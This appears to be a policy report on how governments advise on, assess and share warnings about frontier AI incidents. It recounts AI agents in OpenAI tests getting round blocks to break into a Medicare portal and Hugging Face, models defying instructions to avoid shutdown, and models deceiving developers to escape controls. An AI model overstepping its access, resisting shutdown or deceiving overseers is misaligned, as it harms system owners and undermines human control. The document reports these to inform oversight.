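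Governments also do some of this work in private. In May 2023 intelligence analysts in Canada's Privy Council Office warned of unexpected leaps in AI capability that could lead to "strategic surprise". They marked the document, the *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Risk Inventory* (2023), for official use only, but a commission on foreign interference later released it. Ministers have probably received more advice about frontier models than the published reports suggest.

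### How close advisers should sit to diplomats

Practitioners disagree about whether a science adviser should work alongside diplomats or at a distance from them. FMSTAN's members favour having advisers inside the ministry as well as experts outside it. An inside adviser knows which negotiation is coming up, hears questions while there is still time to answer them, and can correct a misleading sentence before the ambassador uses it. Tateo Arimoto, an adviser to the head of Japan's science and technology agency, argues in CSIR-NIScPR's *Science Diplomacy* (2026), an Indian digest, that governments should treat research policy, science advice and science diplomacy as parts of one system. If he is right, an adviser who never meets the negotiators leaves science advice disconnected from diplomacy.

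Those who prefer to keep science advisers at a distance from diplomats worry that advisers will be swayed by what their colleagues want to hear. Diplomats represent their country's interests, and a test result can damage those interests even when it is correct. The Royal Society warns that some governments may misuse science advisers for political ends. It also says that during the pandemic some of the public came to see scientists as campaigners for the restrictions they recommended. When scientists are seen this way, people who dislike the policy stop believing the evidence.

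The Geneva Science and Diplomacy Anticipator (GESDA), a foundation created by the Swiss government and the canton and city of Geneva, offers itself as an "honest broker" between the two sides. It brings scientists, diplomats and companies together to discuss technologies 5, 10 and 25 years ahead, and takes no position on what they should decide. In March 2026 it ran such a session in New Delhi for about 60 people, with the Swiss embassy and the office of India's principal scientific adviser. GESDA's *AI in 2026* (2026) names advanced AI as one of the clearest cases of technology advancing faster than the bodies meant to govern it. But a broker that works on a scale of years would not be much help to a minister who has to decide this week whether to warn the banks. Oweke argues in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that the UN's scientific panel on AI also faces a difficulty,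 since it has to combine independence with political legitimacy.

The case for advisers working closely with government seems stronger for frontier models than for climate change or fisheries. Climate scientists outside government can read the same data as those inside it, but much of the evidence on an unreleased model is confidential. Staying outside would protect an adviser's independence but might leave them with only press reports to assess.

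But the pressure on an inside adviser is also greater with frontier models, because a blunt report can put access to the next model at risk. If an alarming result had reached the Foreign Office while Britain was lobbying to restore UK AISI's access, colleagues could sincerely have asked the adviser to soften it, without anyone ordering a change.

Japan's arrangement is a partial answer. Its current adviser, like his predecessor, comes from academia and has the support of a co-adviser and an advisory board. The ministry's director-general for disarmament, non-proliferation and science attended the board's meeting in March 2026, so the scientists and diplomats meet while keeping separate roles. An adviser who can return to a university also has less to lose by delivering bad news.

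Rules about who can change the text would help wherever the adviser works. Diplomats could be allowed to comment on a draft and decide which governments receive it, but not to change its figures for the number of attempts and the range, or its list of what the test left out. The testers could approve those parts, and the adviser could keep a dated copy. If an ambassador later told an ally that the risk was small, ministers and Parliament's committees could check whether the evidence had supported that claim.

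## Writing shared scientific assessments

Governments that will not share test results with each other can still agree on what published research shows. Britain would need to trust China a great deal to send it a confidential finding about an American model, and the developer would probably object. But neither government discloses anything confidential when scientists summarise publicly available papers. If diplomats accept the summary, they can spend less time in negotiations arguing over whether a danger exists. UN Secretary-General António Guterres, in *Amid Rising Global Tensions, Secretary-General Urges Trusted Scientific Guidance on Artificial Intelligence*, described this as moving "from competing claims to shared facts".

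Two groups of scientists write shared assessments of frontier AI. One produces the International AI Safety Report, which Britain commissioned, and the other is the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Both include people whose governments are unlikely to exchange confidential results. China, which is outside the International Network, nominated an adviser to the Safety Report, and the UN panel has members from China, Iran, Russia and the United States. These scientists do not commit their governments to anything, so they can agree more easily, but their agreement is less valuable to a negotiator.

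### The International AI Safety Report

Governments asked for the *International AI Safety Report* at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. According to the report, published by the UK government, Britain commissioned Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, to chair it. An interim version appeared in May 2024, the first full edition in January 2025 and the second edition in February 2026 (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026).

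More than 30 people wrote the second edition. Outside specialists commented on early drafts. The writers then sent a combined draft to a panel of government nominees, a group of senior researchers, and reviewers from companies and civil society. They used the comments "where appropriate". UK AISI and Mila, the Montreal research institute that Bengio founded, provided the secretariat.

The government nominees may give only technical feedback and cannot make the writers change the text. They are also expected to promote the findings at home. According to the UK government's list, Canada's nominee in July 2025 was Mona Nemer, its chief science adviser, so one of the people who commented on the draft also advises ministers. Australia's nominee came from its national science agency. *International AI safety report 2026* (2025), from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, summarises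 the findings for Australian readers.

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) lists 29 nominating countries, along with the UN, the OECD and the European Union. The United States is not among them. The US government therefore lacked the formal chance to comment that Rwanda had, although American academics helped write the report and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft reviewed it. The report does not explain why the United States is missing.

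The writers describe the range of possibilities in the text. They consider it plausible, for example, that AI progress to 2030 will slow or stop, continue at its current rate, or speed up dramatically because AI systems help with AI research. They also used new scenarios and forecasts from the OECD and the Forecasting Research Institute. The published account of the process mentions no votes and no procedure for a nominee to record a dissent. A minister can learn from the text that the experts are uncertain, but not how many favour each possibility or whether a country's nominee objected.

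Forewords let ministers from the host governments express their priorities without letting them edit the science. Kanishka Narayan wrote about Britain's international partnerships, while India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, called for fair access to computing power and data.

The second edition is narrower than the first. It covers "emerging risks" from the most capable general-purpose AI and leaves out bias, environmental effects, privacy and copyright, partly to avoid duplicating the UN panel's work. Readers who want a full account of the harm AI does today need other sources.

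A year is a long time between editions, so the team published two shorter updates in October and November 2025, one on new capabilities and the other on safeguards. The 2026 edition builds on both (Dear Hueman, *International AI Safety Report 2026 capabilities outpacing safeguards*, 2026). Such updates let the writers cover changes in one fast-moving subject without revising every chapter.

### The UN panel

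The UN General Assembly created its panel by consensus in August 2025. The panel must produce an annual report on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI, and it may publish "thematic briefs" when it sees a need. It may also update the General Assembly up to twice a year. Its reports must be relevant to policy without telling governments what to do, and military uses of AI are outside its mandate.

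Anyone could apply to join the panel, and more than 2,600 people from over 140 countries did, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*. The secretary-general chose 40 for their expertise and for a balance of regions, disciplines and sexes, taking account of governments' nominations. No country could have more than two members. Minkara reports that the General Assembly voted in February 2026 to appoint them for three years. Ukraine supported the panel but raised a possible conflict of interest involving an expert Russia had nominated, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*.

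The members first met on 3 March and elected two co-chairs, Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who has won the Nobel Peace Prize. They then had four months to agree on working methods and write a report for the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which began in Geneva on 6 July.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) warned in its preliminary report that government experts mainly receive the test data that developers choose to share. It also found that most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess frontier models. The panel's members describe the report as a "broad consensus" and do not expect everyone on the panel to endorse every point.

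The panel published its first thematic brief on 21 September 2026. It covers an incident that summer in which AI agents escaped the limits of OpenAI's cybersecurity tests and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. The brief defines loss of control as a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. The members concluded that stopping these agents did not prove that people could control more capable ones.

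*AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, draws on disclosures by both companies, an independent investigation by METR and wider research. It does not estimate how likely a severe loss of control is or when it might happen. It makes no recommendations, but describes methods from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity that governments could consider.

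The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), states that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling". The web page for the brief is less dramatic, calling the incident a warning of "one possible route" to losing control. A science adviser briefing a minister should use the web page's description. The adviser should also give the date of the brief's version, because it is an "advance unedited" text that the panel may replace.

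At the end of September, the panel's only listed publications were the preliminary report and this brief. There was probably no second brief by late November, because Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* was still citing the September one. The next annual report is due for the Global Dialogue in New York in May 2027, according to beSpacific's *UN*.

### From a test to a published assessment

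The Hugging Face incident began in a test, so tracking it is one way to measure how long evidence from tests takes to reach a shared assessment.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| February 2026 | Bengio describes the rapid rise of autonomous agents as a key new risk |
| May to July | OpenAI's agents get round network restrictions during training and tests |
| 6–7 July | Governments meet in Geneva, with the UN panel's preliminary report before them |
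| 11–13 July | The agents compromise Hugging Face's systems |
| 19 July | OpenAI detects suspicious activity in its own systems |
| August | OpenAI publishes a technical report |
| 21 September | The UN panel publishes its brief |
| May 2027 | The panel's next annual report is due |

The brief came out ten weeks after the breach ended and about four months after the agents first misbehaved. The panel probably spent only three to seven weeks working with OpenAI's technical report. This is very fast for an international committee but too slow for a warning. If an institute had made the same finding three weeks before a model's release and the panel had taken ten weeks to publish it, the model would already have been on sale for seven weeks.

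The preliminary report described models that broke safety instructions in laboratory tests to avoid being shut down, and governments discussed it only days before the breach. Without thematic briefs, the panel would have had to wait for an annual report in May 2027, ten months after the breach, to add the real case. If the next International AI Safety Report appears in February 2027, it will come seven months after the breach, although a short update could be quicker.

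The assessments had prepared readers for the general problem, but they did not predict that OpenAI's agents would attack Hugging Face. At the India AI Impact Summit in February, Bengio warned about agents that run for long periods, use passwords and the internet, and interact with each other, according to Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level Insights from Digital Ministers Of* (2026). A government that took the warning seriously had five months to ask which of its own systems such an agent could reach.

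Oweke, who used to negotiate on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, notes that the panel's quicker briefs get less scientific scrutiny than its annual reports. Publishing an unedited version and correcting it later seems a reasonable compromise, as long as readers look for the corrections.

### Unpublished results and the secretary-general's invitation

Both groups summarise existing research, and neither can require a developer or an institute to hand over results. Some of the people involved know more than the public. UK AISI's secretariat staff work for an institute that tests unreleased models, and the companies that reviewed the Safety Report know about their own unreleased models. A company reviewer might tell the writers that a sentence is out of date, but if the writers relied on a secret result, readers could not check it.

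In the invented case of the model that succeeded in 20 of 100 attacks, neither group could use the result until the institute published it. By then, the developer would have decided what the institute could test, and the institute would have decided what to release. Public evidence may therefore understate what models can do. It may also overstate their abilities, since companies like to publicise impressive ones.

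In a post on X on the day the brief appeared, Guterres encouraged outside experts, including those at "frontier AI labs & safety institutes", to engage with the panel (Asianet Newsable, 2026). The panel could already consult outside experts informally, so the invitation gave it no new powers. Guterres did not explain in the post what labs and institutes should contribute or how the panel would protect anything confidential. It is not publicly known whether any lab or institute accepted.

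The European Union has a panel of experts that advises on its AI Act. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, each member must keep the information they receive confidential and publish a declaration of interests. The UN panel could adopt similar rules for handling confidential material. But if its conclusions rested on secret evidence, governments without an AI safety institute would have to take them on trust, and others might reject them.

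Labs and institutes could help without creating this problem by checking a draft for errors or publishing a particular result that the panel needs. An institute that wants its work in a shared assessment should also publish the test details it would send a partner, since the scientists will be reluctant to cite a score without them.

### How the two compare

| | International AI Safety Report | UN panel |
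|---|---|---|
| Who decides the text | The chair and writers | The 40 members |
| What governments do | Nominate advisers, who may comment | Appoint the members, but do not approve the text |
| Who provides the secretariat | UK AISI and Mila | The UN's digital technology office, with staff from two other UN agencies |
| How often it publishes | About once a year, with short updates | Once a year, with thematic briefs |
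| Access to unpublished results | No right to them | No right to them, but may consult outside experts |
| Countries without an institute | Can comment if they have a nominee | Can apply for membership; all states get the reports at the same time |

Some countries without an institute can nominate an adviser to the Safety Report, but only because Britain invited them to Bletchley Park in 2023. Nigeria and Rwanda have nominees, but Senegal and Uganda do not. The UN panel has members from 37 countries, including Senegal, Uganda, Burkina Faso, Cabo Verde and Saint Kitts and Nevis.

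This wider membership may influence what the panel notices. The preliminary report says that safeguards may not suit the way people use AI in different regions, and gives the example of a scam in East Africa that uses mobile money and local languages. It also suggests regional AI safety institutes and temporary postings for regulators to build expertise. But a government cannot learn from the report whether the chatbot in its hospitals has weak safeguards in its own language, so it still needs someone who can test the chatbot.

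The two groups overlap. Bengio leads one and co-chairs the other, and two of the Safety Report's senior advisers, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, are members of the UN panel. Both groups also read much of the same research, so an adviser should be cautious about presenting any agreement between them as confirmation from two independent sources.

### The climate precedent

People often compare the UN's AI panel with the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which has assessed climate science for governments since 1988. Governments help decide which questions the IPCC examines, review its drafts, and approve its summary for policymakers line by line. Oweke argues that this involvement makes governments more likely to accept the findings, while scientists keep responsibility for the evidence.

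An IPCC cycle lasts six or seven years, and Oweke notes that approval has become harder as climate change has become more politicised. A seven-year assessment of AI that started when ChatGPT was launched in late 2022 would finish in late 2029. A similar body for biodiversity takes about three years to complete an assessment, which would still be too slow for frontier models.

During the negotiations over the AI panel, developing countries wanted governments to have a limited role in guiding its administration and more say in choosing experts. Richer countries strongly opposed any channel for political influence. In the end, governments do not approve the panel's text, and the resolution says little about its working methods. The IPCC's member governments meet to set its rules on conflicts of interest and on how to prepare reports, but the AI panel's members had to work out their own methods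 while writing their first report.

*UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, May 2025) proposed an option between these two positions, in which a council of governments would review the annual report and add footnotes. A government could then put an objection on record without changing what the scientists wrote. Readers would also learn where governments disagree, which they can't learn from either of the current assessments. But the council would need a short deadline, or a government could delay an embarrassing report by arguing over its footnote.

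Climate assessments are a better model for procedure than for gathering evidence. Governments and universities collect much of the world's climate data themselves, but a few companies control access to the frontier AI models that scientists want to study. Protecting the panel from government influence therefore solves only part of the problem.

### Criticisms and replies

The most detailed criticism of the UN panel is *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, by five researchers at Umeå University in Sweden (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026). They point out that the panel names its donors (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) but does not disclose the amounts or conditions, and that it has not published its members' interests. Oweke adds that four of the 40 members work mainly for large American technology companies. Tucker and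 colleagues stress that none of this is evidence that anyone has captured the panel.

The UN replies that members serve in a personal capacity and must disclose any financial, professional or personal interest that could create a conflict. The secretariat does not direct the scientific work, and the UN does not review or approve the findings. These protections are useful, but outsiders cannot check unpublished disclosures. The panel could answer most of this criticism by publishing them, as the European Medicines Agency does for its experts.

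Tucker and colleagues also object that the preliminary report plays down disagreement, although the panel's mandate is to document it. Forty experts from so many fields must have disagreed about something important, and readers cannot tell from "broad consensus" what it was. The members had only four months, which may explain the omission in a preliminary report but would be a weaker excuse in May 2027. Tucker and colleagues want the panel to set out competing views and state how strong the evidence is for each.

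A third objection is that the panel relies heavily on developers' figures to describe what AI can do, even though it warns that developers test their own products. The September brief was a partial improvement. It drew on METR's investigation and on accounts from both OpenAI and Hugging Face, which, as the victim, had little reason to protect OpenAI. But the panel still depended on what the companies and METR chose to publish.

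Critics also dispute the panel's choice of subjects. Tucker and colleagues think the preliminary report gives too much attention to frontier AI and catastrophic risks and too little to the harm existing systems do. McNeil (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN’s Vision Entrenches It*, argues that questions such as how a country should attract private investment in AI are political, whatever the panel says about its scientific mandate. The panel says it describes options and leaves the choice to governments. That answers the charge of making policy, but the panel still chooses which options to describe and has not explained how.

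The International AI Safety Report raises a similar question about independence. Britain commissioned it and holds the copyright, and UK AISI, which needs the goodwill of AI companies for its tests, helps run the secretariat. IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions* mentions only UK AISI as the secretariat, so readers may well think the report is a British government document. Bengio's other roles add to the overlap, since his organisation LawZero has an Alignment Project grant. The writers say they had full discretion over the content. There is no public sign that Britain or a company changed a finding, but publishing the reviewers' comments and the writers' responses would make this easier to verify.

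Both groups may also be too cautious to give early warnings. Bengio wants researchers to avoid any statement that might turn out to be wrong, especially when governments could act on it, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *When Autonomous AI Tests the Limits of Oversight*. This rule protects the scientists' credibility, but an assessment may then omit a real danger because the evidence is still weak. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act too early may adopt ineffective measures, while those that wait for proof may act too late. A minister who finds no mention of a danger in either assessment should therefore ask an institute whether anyone has tested for it.

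## Telling other governments about an incident

A government may need to act the same day if an AI agent has entered its computers, whereas a shared assessment can wait ten weeks. The government learns of the event through an incident notice, a message sent to notify an affected or responsible body that an AI system has caused, or nearly caused, serious harm.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) separates incident reporting from routine sharing of findings and incident response, which people often confuse with it. Routine sharing happens all the time and in every direction, whereas a company reports an incident to an authority because a particular event has happened. Incident response means stopping the harm and repairing the damage. The Forum warns that a government can require reports without having anyone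 able to act on them. In September 2026, an Australian agency took almost 36 hours to notice a detailed notification it had received from OpenAI.

### From detection to publication

No treaty sets out who must warn whom when a company's AI agent gets into a computer abroad. The steps below would cover most cases. "Cyber agency" here means the government body that defends a country's networks, such as the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD).

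1. The developer or the victim detects the event, and tells the cyber agency in its own country the same day.
2. The developer contains the event by stopping the agent and preserving the logs. Its security team speaks directly to the victim's, with help from the victim's cyber agency.
3. The developer identifies whose systems the agent reached and in which country. If the trail ends at a hosting company, the two countries' cyber agencies work out who the owner is.
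4. The developer notifies the owner and the affected country's cyber agency at the same time. The institute in the developer's country tells its counterpart what the model can do. If the system belongs to a government, the foreign ministries speak too.
5. The developer corrects its first account as it learns more, and sends each correction to everyone who received the original. The institutes check whether the new account fits what they know about the model.
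6. The developer and the affected government publish on an agreed date, once the owner has closed the opening. Both foreign ministries see the text a day earlier.

These steps can overlap. A developer that knows which country is affected should not wait until it has contained the event to send a notice.

Foreign ministries have a role because an AI agent going through a government's files looks much like espionage. Until somebody explains that a test went wrong, the affected government may reasonably suspect the state where the AI company is based of spying. The company can explain what happened, but a suspicious government will also want to hear it from the company's home government.

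### The Medicare portal

On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent was researching public spending on medicines in an internal test. It tried to get information from a Medicare statistics website run by Services Australia, the agency that administers Medicare. When the site blocked some of its requests, the agent got round the blocks and read non-public files. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the files contained aggregate statistics and internal file names, and that OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records.

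OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, after reviewing billions of training and test runs. The company wrote to Services Australia on 10 September, 83 days after the agent got in, counting in either country's time zone. The usual count of 84 days mixes the two zones, because it was already 19 June in Canberra at the time.

The Australian government reviewed the incident but has not released the findings. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese suggested that national security was the reason, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. The most detailed public account of who knew what comes from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages, which Katy Gallagher, the minister for government services, released on 23 November at a senator's request. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* sets out the sequence of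 events.

| Australian eastern time | Who learned of the breach |
|---|---|
| 10 September, 2.42 am | Nobody: OpenAI's email arrives in a mailbox for security tips from the public |
| 11 September, 2.12 pm | Services Australia's security team, on its daily check of the mailbox |
| 15 September, 5.26 pm | ASD, after the security team confirms the weakness; the website goes offline at 6 pm |
| 17 September | Gallagher's senior advisers |
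| 19 September | The offices of the prime minister, his deputy and other ministers; the National Cyber Security Coordinator; Australia's AI Safety Institute |
| 24 September | The public, when Albanese announces it in New York |

The public announcement came 97 days after the breach. OpenAI took up to 54 days to discover the incident and another 29 to report it. The news then took nine days to reach the prime minister's office and five more to reach the public. A law requiring companies to report incidents they have discovered would shorten only the 29-day period. How soon a developer discovers an incident depends on how closely it watches its own agents.

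OpenAI says it now monitors models in training in real time. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary inquiry on 6 October that the monitoring had let the company warn the state of New South Wales about a later incident within 48 hours (KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*).

ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that Albanese called both the delay and the way OpenAI gave notice unacceptable. The email's content was better than its delivery. It described what the agent had read and written, reported no sign that the agent had seen personal information, and offered a briefing with supporting evidence, but OpenAI sent it to a public mailbox. Kwon explained that staff had considered the breach a technical matter and wanted to reach their technical counterparts.

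OpenAI had other ways to reach the government. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, met Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, about a week before the email, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. It is unclear whether Altman knew about the breach when they met.

Some of the delay was on Australia's side. Services Australia rated the incident "low" in impact, which was a fair measure of the harm but didn't account for the cause. A foreign company's AI system had ignored a refusal and broken into a government website without anyone telling it to, and it might have accessed other agencies' websites too. If officials had been required to refer every incident caused by an AI agent to the institute, whatever its impact, the institute could have asked OpenAI about this one on the day the security team confirmed the weakness.

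On Saturday 19 September, one of Gallagher's staff texted Garrett McDonald, Services Australia's head of information security, to ask whether the agency had involved the AI Safety Institute. He replied that it had not, because his team had concentrated on checking the report and limiting the damage. The staff member suggested advising the institute on Monday, "as we will get asked when they were advised". Kate Conroy, who runs the institute, was in touch with McDonald soon afterwards.

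Information Age's timeline includes nobody from Australia's foreign ministry up to that evening. Albanese had left for the United States on 18 September, and he raised the breach directly with Altman while in New York for the UN General Assembly (The Straits Times' *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese’s AI safeguards push* (2026)). This worked because the company was from an allied country and the prime minister happened to be nearby. A smaller country whose leader cannot easily reach Altman would need its diplomats to raise the matter.

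The Australian Federal Police said in November that it had not opened a criminal investigation because it had not received a formal report of a crime. A government that wants the police to consider such cases has to decide who will report them.

The first public account soon needed additions. In September Marles said that the agent's contact with three other Australian websites appeared to be "entirely normal". Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that, by the October hearing, OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had accessed data, some of it non-public, within at least five federal and state government websites. That total may include the later New South Wales incident, so it does not prove Marles wrong. Either way, a foreign ministry that had passed on the September account would have had to send an update.

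OpenAI also told the inquiry that it had notified more than 100 organisations around the world about incidents involving its agents. A notice to an organisation may never reach its government. In Australia the recipient was a public agency, and the prime minister's office still did not hear for nine days. If the recipient is a private hospital or a university, its government may hear nothing unless someone there is legally required to report the incident or feels a duty to.

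### Hugging Face and Gemini

Two other cases from 2026 involved very different delays. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. Incidents during tests of Google's Gemini took place in May and were confirmed in September.

| | Medicare portal | Hugging Face | Gemini tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event | 19 June, Australian time | 11–13 July | May |
| Developer connects it to its own model | By 12 August | 20 July | Date not established |
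| Victim learns of it | 11 September, from the developer's email | By 16 July | Date not established |
| First public account | 24 September | 16 July | September |
| From event to public account | 97 days | 3 to 5 days | 3 to 5 months |

According to OpenAI's technical report, Hugging Face disclosed the attack four days before OpenAI concluded that its own agents had probably carried it out. The victim therefore did most of the detection. In the Medicare case, the victim had noticed nothing for almost three months, and Kwon agreed with a suggestion that the breach might never have come to light without OpenAI's email. OpenAI discovered the Australian incident because it began looking for similar incidents after the Hugging Face attack.

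The Gemini dates are too imprecise to compare closely. They also show when the incidents were publicly confirmed, which may not be when the people affected learned of them. A company may warn a victim privately months before it confirms anything in public.

In each case, speed depended mostly on who first noticed the incident. A country that monitors its own networks well can find an intruder within days, as Hugging Face did. Without such monitoring, a country has to rely on the developer, so the countries with the weakest defences will depend most on notices from abroad.

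### A fast notice or an accurate one

ITPro reports that OpenAI attributed the delay between discovery and notification to "validating and investigating the facts". At the hearing, Kwon dropped this justification and said it was better to inform people "even with partial information". The company now notifies affected parties immediately and sends regular updates, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026).

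One argument for waiting comes from the Frontier Model Forum, which argues that short deadlines produce unreliable reports if companies are expected to have already worked out the cause or measured the full impact. It also worries that broad definitions will make serious reports hard to find among trivial ones. The Forum speaks for the companies that would have to file these reports, so it has an interest in keeping those duties narrow, but the problem is real. If OpenAI had sent its 100 notices to 100 foreign ministries, few of the diplomats would have known which ones mattered.

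A mistaken early notice wastes some of the recipient's time. Services Australia took about four days, including a weekend, to confirm that the weakness was real, so a false alarm would have wasted about that long. A late notice gives attackers more time to exploit the weakness. Tony Burke, Australia's home affairs minister, said that attackers used to take about two and a half years to exploit a weakness after somebody detected it, and that AI has cut this to about ten hours. Even if the true figure is several times longer, the mailbox check alone took at least that long.

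European cyber security law offers a way to report incidents both quickly and accurately. Under the NIS2 directive, operators of essential services send an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report within about a month. The early warning can be very short and isn't expected to explain the cause. A developer could follow the same timetable, starting when it has good reason to think that its model was involved.

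The notice below describes an invented incident. It leaves out how the agent got in, because the first readers may not be the people who will repair the system and the message may spread further than the sender intends. The technical details should go separately to the system owner's security team.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Reference | Incident 14, version 1; replaces nothing |
| Times | Event: 3 March, 02.10 to 02.40 UTC. Discovered: 5 March, 09.00 UTC |
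| System and country | Public website of the Portuguese land registry |
| What the AI system did | Read about 40 non-public files; changed nothing that we have found |
| Is it still happening? | No. We stopped the agent on 3 March and have suspended similar tests |
| Model | Unreleased, run by our staff, without the safeguards in our products |
| Intent | We did not instruct the agent to do this |
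| What we do not know | Whether the files contain personal data. We have checked 60% of the logs |
| What you should do now | Restrict access to the site; keep your own logs from 1 March |
| Who else knows | The registry, Portugal's cyber agency, our own cyber agency |
| Who may read this | Recipients and those in their organisations who need it |
| Contact | A named person, a telephone number that someone answers at any hour, and a way to check that this message is genuine |
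| Next version | 7 March, 09.00 UTC, even if nothing has changed |

Giving times in UTC, the international standard, avoids confusion over whether the event took place on 18 or 19 June. Stating what share of the logs the sender has checked is more informative than writing "no evidence of access to personal data", which could be true after a thorough search or no search at all. The recipient also needs a way to check that the notice is genuine, because criminals could easily imitate one to trick an agency into shutting down a website or calling a fake phone number.

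The version number helps when the account changes. If version 3 reports that the files did contain personal data, the foreign ministry can see that its ambassador has only version 1 and send version 3. A correction should also state what was wrong before, since few recipients will compare the two texts line by line.

Publication of an incident needs its own date. On 18 September Australian officials read in the news that OpenAI planned to publish incidents within six business days if they were ready, or 12 if they needed a minor investigation. They worried that OpenAI might announce the Medicare breach before the government was prepared. McDonald wrote that he would ask OpenAI to publish nothing without mutual agreement. As with safeguard weaknesses, a fixed date seems safer than an indefinite delay, though the affected government could be allowed to postpone it once.

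### Who has to report, and to whom

Most reporting rules require a company to notify an authority in the jurisdiction that made the rule. No rule or proposal in the table is known to require notifying every foreign government that an incident affects.

| | Who reports to whom | Time limit | Notice to foreign governments |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models to the AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm | No duty outside the EU |
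| California | Frontier developers to the state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | No |
| New York, from January 2027 | Large frontier developers to the state | 72 hours | No |
| United Kingdom | Mandatory reporting is a proposal | No duty yet | No duty yet |
| Australia, planned | Frontier AI companies operating there to the Australian government | "Rapidly"; no period announced | None announced |
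| Voluntary practice | Developers to the organisations affected | OpenAI: immediately | The developer decides |

The European duty covers "serious incidents", which include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, lasting disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. Companies that sign the code of practice accept firmer deadlines, including five days for a serious cyber security breach. The AI Office may, but need not, share confidential information with regulators outside the EU that have a confidentiality agreement with it.

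Under the EU's NIS2 directive, if an incident affects more than one EU country, the authority that receives the report must inform the others. But the directive does not apply outside the EU. It also binds the organisation that suffers the incident rather than the developer of the AI system, so it helps little when the victim has not noticed the incident.

Under California's law, a developer's duty to report an incident depends mostly on whether someone was injured. For example, a developer must report a loss of control over a model if it causes death or bodily injury. It must also report a model that deceives the developer to escape its controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The Medicare breach injured nobody, so it would probably not have qualified unless the agent had also deceived OpenAI in that way. The law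 lets the state pass reports to the federal government but makes no similar provision for foreign governments.

How much mandatory reporting in Britain helps other countries will depend partly on whether the final rules let the recipient of a report forward it. If the rules promise companies strict confidentiality and include no provision for partners abroad, British officials who learn of an incident in Canada could have to ask the company's permission before warning the Canadian government.

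Australia has announced the most direct response to a failed notice. On 10 November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of its review, including one to "consider" mandatory reporting with a time limit. The recommendations create no duty and set no start date (EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026)). Albanese went further and promised standards, enforced by a regulator, that would make companies notify the government of incidents (Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026)). The government expects to announce details by the end of 2026 and introduce the legislation in 2027.

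The review also recommended exploring protection for companies that report incidents and near misses early. Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) reports that the proposal is based on Australia's existing "Limited Use" rules, which restrict how the government may use what companies tell its cyber security officials. The same review suggested a criminal offence for companies that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent harm by their models. This conflicts somewhat with encouraging early reports, because lawyers will advise a company that might face prosecution to say little until the facts are clear, which is how OpenAI lost 29 days. Legislators could reduce the conflict by barring prosecutors from using the early notice itself as evidence, while still letting them investigate the event by other means.

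A notification duty like Australia's helps only the country that imposes it. If fifty governments each required their own notice, a developer whose agent had reached systems in all fifty countries would have to fill in fifty forms with different deadlines and definitions. The developer would probably notify the countries with the largest fines first.

### Linking national systems

*Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a report led by experts from Beijing and Cambridge for the Beijing-based World Internet Conference, proposes coordinated incident reporting and joint response. It assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30 per cent, or at most seven, had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. The assessment used public information up to the end of August, so it would have missed secret arrangements and anything governments set up after the Medicare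 breach became public.

Other fields have already linked their systems. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) points to the International Health Regulations and to the International Atomic Energy Agency's standard vocabulary for classifying nuclear incidents. A 1986 convention on nuclear accidents also requires a state to notify, directly or through the agency, any country that a release of radiation may affect.

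The health rules are the closest fit. Each country has a contact point that others can reach at any time. When a country detects an unusual outbreak, it assesses whether the outbreak has a serious effect on public health, is unexpected, could spread abroad, or could lead to restrictions on travel or trade. If at least two of these apply, the country must notify the World Health Organization within 24 hours of its assessment.

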